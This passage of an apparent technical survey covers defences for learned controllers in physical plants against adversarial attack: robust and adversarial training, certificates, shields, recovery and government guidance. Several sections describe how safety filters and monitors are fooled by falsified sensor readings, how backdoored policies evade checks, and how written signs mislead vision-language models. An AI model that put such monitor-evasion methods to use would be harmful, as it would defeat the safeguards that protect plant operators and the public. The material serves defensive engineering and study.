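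Published lists of incidents do not always separate research demonstrations from real attacks. In *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)*, Noruzoliaee and Nazari (2025) present several examples as "documented incidents". In one, researchers took control of a car's steering and brakes through its internal network. Another is the use of false lidar and camera signals to mislead automated vehicles, for which they name no attacker, victim or date. The list also includes false satellite positions, intrusions into traffic-light networks and ransomware, none of which requires adversarial machine learning.

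Fake traffic jams in navigation apps come closer to adversarial machine learning, because they mislead an algorithm through its ordinary inputs. But creating them takes many false position reports, not a pattern tuned to a model's errors. The list therefore contains no confirmed malicious use of adversarial machine learning against a physical system. This does not rule out such attacks, because the list comes from the introduction to a research survey, not from a search of accident files, recalls or reports on industrial intrusions.

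To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the altered object or data, the version of the model that was running, evidence that the alteration caused the error, and evidence of intent. A press report of a crash or recall is not enough without a regulator's record containing this evidence. News coverage of laboratory work requires similar care. The Italian car magazine MotorBox rightly told readers that the experiments with written signs do not prove that cars on sale are vulnerable.

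Much of the evidence needed to estimate the number of attacks may never exist. If a log records only that a car failed to recognise a stop sign, the entry looks the same whether the sign was dirty, badly lit or altered by an attacker. If ten attacks have taken place and investigators recognise one attack in twenty, the probability that none of the ten is recorded is 60 per cent. If investigators recognised half of all attacks, it would be 0.1 per cent. An empty record is therefore of little use for estimating the number of attacks without knowing how likely investigators are to recognise one.

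How much a record without attacks shows also depends on how many systems an attacker could have targeted. Few industrial plants are known to let a learned policy send commands directly, so even a complete record without attacks would be little evidence of how well such policies resist them. Robotaxis already carry passengers at scale, which gives attackers far more opportunities. A well-investigated record of their rides could put an upper limit on how often attacks cause crashes, but not on how often attackers try and fail.

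Public knowledge of weaknesses is also incomplete because some affected products are not named. Wang and colleagues told the maker of car 2 about the two signs that had worked, but under their agreement with the manufacturers, they did not name the brand in the paper, so owners cannot tell from it whether their own car is affected.

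## Defences: robust training, certificates, safe fallback and recovery

Operators have to protect a learned controller without knowing how often it will be attacked. Engineers can train the policy to react less to false sensor readings, prove a limit on the harm an attacker can do, add a monitor that overrides dangerous commands, or plan how to restore the plant after an attack. Each defence relies on assumptions about what the attacker can reach, and it may fail if the attacker reaches one more sensor.

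### Penalising changes of action

A false reading does harm only if it changes the policy's action, so training can penalise such changes. In the notation of the state-adversarial decision process, the training program looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − κ·E[max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))]

J is the expected return without an attack. D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true state s and the false state ŝ. E averages over the states the policy visits, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The program has to find the worst ŝ for every state. A gradient search is fast but can miss it. Bounding the network's output over B(s) covers every possible ŝ, but it overestimates how large D can be, which can make the policy more cautious than necessary.

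Too heavy a penalty makes control worse. In the earlier example, the plant is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), and an attacker who shifts the reading by up to 0.1 can change the command of a controller with gain k by at most 0.1k. The table compares that change with the largest deviation in x the attacker can cause.

| Gain k | Largest change of command | Largest deviation under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
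| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Lowering the gain from 1.9 to 1.1 greatly reduces the deviation under attack. At 0.2, the command hardly reacts to a false reading, but the deviation is larger than at 0.6 because the controller also corrects real errors too slowly. It needs 22 steps to shrink an ordinary deviation to a tenth of its size, compared with 4 at 0.6. Below 0.1, the plant diverges even without an attacker.

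Trained policies can show the same trade-off. In the demonstration-guided study, regularisation halved the normal reward on the drone task. Schott and colleagues also list methods that change the network instead of the objective. A recurrent policy uses a sequence of readings, which limits the effect of any single false reading. Distillation trains a small network to copy the output probabilities of a larger one, but the resulting policy is still open to effective attacks.

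### Training against a learned attacker

Adversarial training targets the result of an attack, not the change of action. It looks for the policy that does best against its own worst attacker:

maximise over π the minimum over ν of E[Σ γᵗR]

ν is the attacker's rule for choosing false states. The usual method holds the policy fixed while an attacker trains against it, then trains the policy against that attacker, and repeats. The attacker's strength is hard to choose. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that an overly strong attacker can make the task unsolvable, so the policy learns nothing, while a weak one adds little robustness. In Trodden and colleagues' example, for instance, no policy can withstand the attacker, so training against it would be pointless.

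According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), early robust policies failed against stronger attacks, whereas policies trained in alternation with a learned attacker can withstand them. But the attacker learns from the behaviour of a fixed policy, so what it has learned goes out of date as the policy changes during training. The paper proposes a "virtual" alternation for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from stored experience as well as from new trials.

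A defence can also look strong because the attackers used to test it were badly trained. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method on each simulated robot against 2,328 learned attackers, with 1,000 episodes per attacker. Earlier studies used far fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216. If one training run in a hundred produces an attacker that finds a policy's weakness, the chance that every attacker misses it is 74 per cent with 30 attackers and below one in ten billion with 2,328.

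Those attackers come from only three families of methods, so a weakness that none of the three looks for could go undetected however many runs are made. The researchers also trained several policies per method, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, and reported the one that did best in the full test. This is a fair way to find a method's best policy, but an engineer who trains only one policy should expect a worse result.

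### Training against false commands

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained a policy against false commands to the actuators, while most work on robust policies at the time dealt with false sensor readings. They used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier, and the greedy attack from that experiment. The attack altered every command during training, and the policy learned from the results.

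A score of 2.5 to 3.0 means the spacecraft landed and switched off its engines. Between 1.0 and 2.5, it landed but kept firing them, and below 1.0, it crashed or flew out of view. Each figure in the table is an average of good and bad landings.

| Policy | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Training against false commands | 2.21 | 2.39 |

This robustness did not reduce performance in normal operation under the budget used in the table. That budget let the changes to the two engine commands add up to at most 1, or 0.5 each if split equally. A second budget limited the square root of their summed squares to 1, which allows about 0.7 each. Policies trained under the second budget took about twice as long to settle and scored 1.74 without an attack, a fifth less than ordinary policies.

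Both experiments used the same greedy attack for training and testing, so they don't show whether the policy would resist an attacker who plans ahead or one who learns to steer the vehicle to a chosen place.

### A region that contains itself

Tests cannot rule out an attack that nobody tried. A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including those that nobody has thought of. In the pole-balancing study of 2019, Wang and colleagues built one for a neural network in a control loop. Their method has four steps:

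1. Assume that all readings stay within some region around the target.
2. Bound the network's output for every reading in that region.
3. Calculate how far the plant could move if the attacker's errors and the network's output always pushed in the worst direction within their bounds.
4. If all the resulting readings lie inside the assumed region, stop. Otherwise, enlarge the region and repeat.

When the method stops at step 4, the plant can never leave the region, because readings inside it can only be followed by other readings inside it. If the region grows beyond the operator's limit before then, the method has not shown whether the plant is safe.

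The rippled controller from an earlier section, u = −0.6x + 0.01·sin(200x), provides a numerical example of these steps. It again controls the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), and the attacker may falsify each reading by up to 0.1. The linear part of the controller halves the deviation at each step, so errors of at most e per step add up to at most 2e. The attacker adds at most 0.06 per step, and the ripple adds at most 0.01.

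| Round | Readings assumed within | Largest ripple | Deviation within | Resulting readings within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The third round adds no states outside the region, so the deviation can never exceed 0.14. The small-gain test can't prove anything about this controller because it uses only the ripple's steepest slope, which is 2, and the test allows at most 0.5 at this gain. A slope of 2 would turn a reading of 0.2 into a command of 0.4, although the real ripple never exceeds 0.01.

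Wang and colleagues' comparison on the pole also favoured the new method. The small-gain test, which they call the Lipschitz-based baseline, could certify false readings of at most 0.014 degrees, however far the operator allowed the pole to tilt. At a permitted tilt of 0.7 degrees, the new method certified false readings 5.3 times as large, or about 0.07 degrees. The baseline had an advantage in this comparison, because the team estimated the network's slope from samples, which can only understate it.

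The designed attack described earlier tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees with false readings of 0.07 degrees. For false readings of that size, the worst case in the linearised model lies between 0.44 degrees and the certificate's bound of 0.7 degrees. For false readings below 0.014 degrees, the attack and the certificate gave nearly the same figure, so little uncertainty remained about the worst case.

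The method also works when the network chooses among a few fixed commands, because it needs a bound on the network's output but doesn't use its slope. It proves that the pole stays within limits, but doesn't prove that it settles at the target.

### When the model or the budget is wrong

The proof applies to the modelled plant, which may differ from the real one. If deviations in the scalar example grow by 30 per cent per step instead of 10, the linear part leaves 0.7 of each deviation instead of half. A constant false reading of 0.1 then produces a deviation of at least 0.16, which exceeds the proved limit of 0.14. The limit also fails if the model is correct but the false readings are 0.2, because the deviation then reaches at least 0.22.

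Engineers can include the model's error in the proof. If they know only that the growth factor lies between 1.0 and 1.2, the provable limit rises from 0.14 to 0.175, and this limit holds for every plant in that range. Wang and colleagues did something similar for the pole. They recorded up to 100 short runs with random commands, fitted a model, refitted it to 100 resampled versions of the data, and used the largest differences as the bound on its error. With 100 runs, they could certify almost as much as with the true linearised model. However, there is still a small chance that the error exceeds this bound, and the method assumes that nobody has tampered with the recordings.

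The pole's network was tiny, but exact verification of large networks can take impractically long, so most tools calculate an enclosure that is somewhat too wide. Newer tools handle more kinds of network. NNV, one of the tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), works layer by layer through convolutional networks, recurrent networks and networks that act as controllers. CORA, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), can check whether a car keeps a safe distance over a given period.

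The competition checks networks in isolation, so good results there are weak evidence about control loops. In a loop, the enclosure from one step is the input to the next. If each step makes the enclosure 5 per cent too wide and nothing shrinks the excess, the result after 50 steps is more than 11 times too wide. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability as a current challenge. No certificate discussed here covers a camera-driven car in traffic, where it would also be hard to specify the budget for a painted road or a printed sign.

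Some certificates guarantee a minimum reward instead of limiting the plant's movement, as in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026). Lost reward is a poor measure of danger, so this guarantee does not replace a proof that, for example, a tank's water level stays within safe limits.

### Shields and fallback controllers

A shield checks each command before the plant carries it out, so the policy itself can remain unverified. Let U(x) be the set of commands that keep the plant safe when its state is x. The version in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) sends the safe command closest to the policy's proposal:

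minimise ‖π(x) − u‖ over u in U(x)

If a tank overflows at 3.0 metres and its level is 2.9 metres, the shield replaces a command that would raise the level by 0.3 metres with one that raises it by 0.1. Looking one step ahead is not always enough, because a fast car one metre from a wall is undamaged but no command can prevent the crash. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore designs shields that always leave the policy a permitted action, even if an adversary chooses the plant's behaviour within the limits of an uncertain model.

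Other shields hand control to a separate controller. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector and a fallback policy that were both trained on simulated attacks. Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial from the results of earlier ones, first searched for small changes to the plant's state that would lead the original policy into an accident. The detector learned to recognise the states that followed such changes, and the fallback policy was rewarded for returning to states that the detector classified as safe. In operation, the fallback takes over whenever the detector raises an alarm.

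The team measured how often the shield prevented an accident that an attack on the original policy would have caused. They also measured how many fewer dangerous states the attacker found when searching again with the shield in place.

| Simulated system | Accidents prevented | Reduction in dangerous states found |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 aircraft | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.9% |
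| Hopper robot, PPO policy | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Ant robot, A2C policy | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 100% |

The shield for the F-16, which had to keep the jet level and within its flight limits, did well both against attacks designed for the unshielded jet and against a new search with the shield in place. The humanoid's shield stopped most of the attacks designed for the unshielded robot, but an attacker who searched again still found about three quarters as many dangerous states as without the shield. Testing only the original attacks would have made the two shields look almost equally good.

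Shielding changed the average reward by only about 6 per cent. Xiong and colleagues give no guarantee, because the detector was trained only on attacks that their search had found, and because no command can keep a robot upright once it is falling too fast. Their attacker changed the true state of the plant, as a gust of wind would, and the shield received an accurate reading of that state, so the results do not show whether the shield works against falsified sensor readings.

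### What happens when the shield reads the same false sensor

Suppose a pump can add at most 0.1 metres per step to a tank that overflows above 3.0 metres. A shield that allows pumping only when the sensor reads 2.9 metres or less prevents every overflow, as long as the reading is accurate. If an attacker subtracts 0.5 metres from the reading, a full tank reads 2.5 metres and the shield still allows pumping.

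*Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) presents attacks in which the attacker sends false measurements that make a dangerous command look harmless, so the safety filter lets it through. Earlier work by some of the same researchers assumed that the attacker had a model of the system. In the newer attack, the attacker doesn't know the plant's equations, the set of states that the filter considers safe, or the settings of the estimator that supplies the filter with state estimates.

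*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) reports that most guarantees for fallback systems allow for errors in the monitor's measurements only if those errors are random. A monitor that randomly misses one danger in a hundred may still be useful, and adding a second, independent monitor with the same miss rate would reduce the misses to one in ten thousand. But an attacker who controls the readings of both monitors can make them miss every danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this common-cause failure when a safety filter and the planner use the same corrupted camera images or map.

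If the attacker's budget is known, the shield can allow for it. With readings that may be 0.1 metres too low, it should permit full pumping only up to a reading of 2.8. *GUARDIAN* (2026) applies this idea to camera images. At each step, a verification tool bounds the position estimates that the perception network could produce for any true image within ε of the received one. The program adds the estimator's ordinary error, which gives a set X of possible states. It accepts the proposed command only if

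min over s in X and d in D of V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0

V is a safety score that is negative for states from which the plant could be forced into danger, and D is the set of possible disturbances. If the command fails this test, the filter replaces it with whichever command is safest for the worst state in X.

The shield interferes more with normal operation as the attacker's budget ε grows. If tank readings may be 1.2 metres too low, the shield can permit full pumping only up to a reading of 1.7 metres, so it interferes even at the normal level of 2.0. It also depends on correct assumptions, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states that a shield guarantees nothing in an environment that violates them. A separate sensor that the attacker cannot reach, such as a mechanical float switch, is often a simpler remedy because it works without an estimate of ε.

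### Working out the true state after an alarm

Detecting an attack does not by itself return the plant to its intended state. In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found far more research on attack detection than on recovery. They surveyed 30 papers from 2014 to 2023 and divided most of the methods into two groups. Shallow recovery repairs the controller's inputs and keeps the controller, while deep recovery switches to a controller designed for recovery.

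Either way, the system usually needs an estimate of its true state. If other sensors measure the same thing, it can leave out the suspicious one or give it less weight. Otherwise, it can start from the last trustworthy state and calculate forward from the commands:

x̂(t+1) = A·x̂(t) + B·u(t)

Some designs keep a protected record of recent sensor readings, because the attack may have begun well before the alarm. The system can then estimate its current state from readings taken before the attack. Without a new measurement, any error in that starting point stays in the estimate. If deviations grow by 10 per cent per step, an initial error of 0.01 becomes about 0.02 after 8 steps and 0.21 after 32.

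When nobody knows which sensors are giving false readings, the program can look for a state that agrees with most of the sensors. In an early result that Lu and colleagues describe, a plant can tolerate false readings from fewer than half of its sensors, so at most 9 out of 20. If half were false and agreed with one another, the program could not determine which half was correct. Trying every set of 9 false sensors would mean checking 167,960 combinations. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, proposes two newer search methods, one of which looks for candidate states with the same value.

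The controller may not need to identify the true state. If one level sensor reads 1.5 metres and another 2.5, it can choose a pump rate that is safe at both levels. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) develops this approach for attacks that leave several possible states, even if those states are arbitrarily far apart. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs less calculation because it chooses safe commands directly from past commands and readings. It replaces the exact safety condition with a stricter one that is easier to check, which makes control more cautious. An extended version is less cautious but needs more calculation.

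### Steering back in time

Once it has an estimate, a recovery controller can plan a path back. One method in the survey chooses a sequence of commands that minimises a cost function, subject to the plant following its known equations, staying within its safe limits throughout and reaching a target region by time T. Later versions use a quadratic cost, which gives smoother paths, or allow nonlinear plants. Researchers tested the quadratic version on five simulated systems, including an aircraft's pitch and a quadrotor, with biased, delayed and replayed readings.

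Delay makes recovery harder. Suppose the strongest command for the earlier plant, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), is 0.2. The table shows how long the plant takes to return to zero at full power, and how much an error in the starting estimate grows in that time.

| Deviation at the start of recovery | Steps needed | Growth of the estimate's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 2-fold |
| 1.9 | 32 | 21-fold |
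| 2.0 or more | Never returns | – |

A slightly slower detector can leave the operator with a much longer recovery and a worse estimate. Beyond 2.0, even an immediate and perfect response is too late.

Recovery can also depend on a correct diagnosis. In a simulated power grid described in the survey, attackers disabled a line and overloaded the grid. A recovery controller with a fixed model kept the current within its limit when the disabled line was correctly identified, but failed when another line was identified instead. A version that learned the grid's behaviour from data recovered despite the same mistake. Such methods need data recorded before the attack, and poisoned data could corrupt what they learn.

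The simplex architecture is a defence against attacks on the controller itself. An unverified controller runs the plant in normal operation, and a simple, verified one takes over while the first restarts. Lu and colleagues describe a design in which the simple controller still uses the plant's sensors, and they assume that no one has tampered with them. A later version restarts components during short periods in which the plant's inertia keeps it within its safe region, whatever an attacker does.

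An attacker can interfere again while a system is recovering from an attack. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) studies this problem in systems that move between separate states through events such as a valve opening. It accepts a recovery path only if the attacker cannot interfere again along it and it leads to a region where the system is robust. Robust recovery is impossible from a state without such a path, so the designer has to keep the system from reaching that state.

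### Official recommendations

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and want every process that uses AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They also want operators to set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum level of performance for the AI system. The agencies recommend checking the system's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, or what a worker sees and hears.

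For data, they prefer designs in which the plant's network pushes selected information out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent connection into the plant. An intruder who takes over a maintenance model in an office network would then have no open path back to the pumps. This suits models that only give advice, but a learned controller has to send commands into the plant, so one-way data flow cannot protect it in the same way.

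The agencies warn most bluntly against language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they are unreliable and invent output. The written signs that misled vision-language models show a further risk, that an attacker can choose the output.

The guidance is voluntary and contains no test of how well its measures resist an attacker. Human oversight helps only if the process is slow enough for an operator to intervene and the operator's screen shows accurate data. Manual operation requires staff who still know how to run the process, and the agencies warn that relying on AI can erode those skills. In a survey reported by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain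 manual operation for more than 48 hours. This figure reflects respondents' beliefs rather than test results, and the blog obtained it through an industry coalition that campaigns for more security funding.

Later American guidance concentrates on intruders in the network. In April 2026, CISA and other departments published a guide to "zero trust" for operational technology, in which a network keeps checking every user, device and message in case an intruder is already inside (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*). The National Security Agency followed in October with an information sheet (ExecutiveGov, *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*). CISA also launched CI Fortify in May, asking operators to prepare to disconnect their plants from outside networks and to restore damaged systems while disconnected (Collins,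 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

These measures make it harder to alter readings or commands in transit, but they don't correct a learned model's errors. For example, they can confirm that an image came from the car's camera, but the model may still misclassify the image if it shows a printed adversarial pattern.

### Which attacks each defence covers

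The table compares the defences by the main ways in which an attacker can mislead or corrupt a learned controller.

| Defence | False readings | False commands | Misleading scene | Poisoned or backdoored policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Within the budget used in training, without proof | Only if training included them | Only if training included similar scenes | No, if the attacker controls the training |
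| Certificate | Every attack within the proved budget | Only if the proof includes them | Rarely, because the budget is hard to define | Yes, if the proof covers the finished policy and the trigger |
| Shield | With an honest sensor or a correct error bound | Only if it acts after the point of attack | With a separate sensor that the scene does not fool | Yes, if the attacker cannot alter the shield |
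| Recovery | After an alarm, with enough trustworthy data | If enough actuators still obey | Only if the detector notices | Yes, with a separate fallback controller |
| Network protection | If the attacker has to enter the network | If the attacker has to enter the network | No | If the attacker has to enter the network |

A shield's position affects which attacks it can stop. A shield on the same computer as the policy checks the command before it crosses the network, so an attacker who rewrites commands in transit gets past it. A shield built into the pump or valve would check the command that arrives. It can also overrule a backdoored policy, since it checks only the command and doesn't need to find the trigger.

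Several defences together protect less than they seem to if they share a weakness. A certificate, a shield and a recovery controller may all rely on the same plant model, fitted to the same recordings. In Digge and colleagues' attack, a false log made an unstable plant look stable. Engineers who fitted their model to such a log could prove the wrong limit, permit the wrong commands and plan the wrong path back, and the three results would agree with one another. Checking the model against a short supervised run, recorded on a system the attacker cannot reach, would protect all three.
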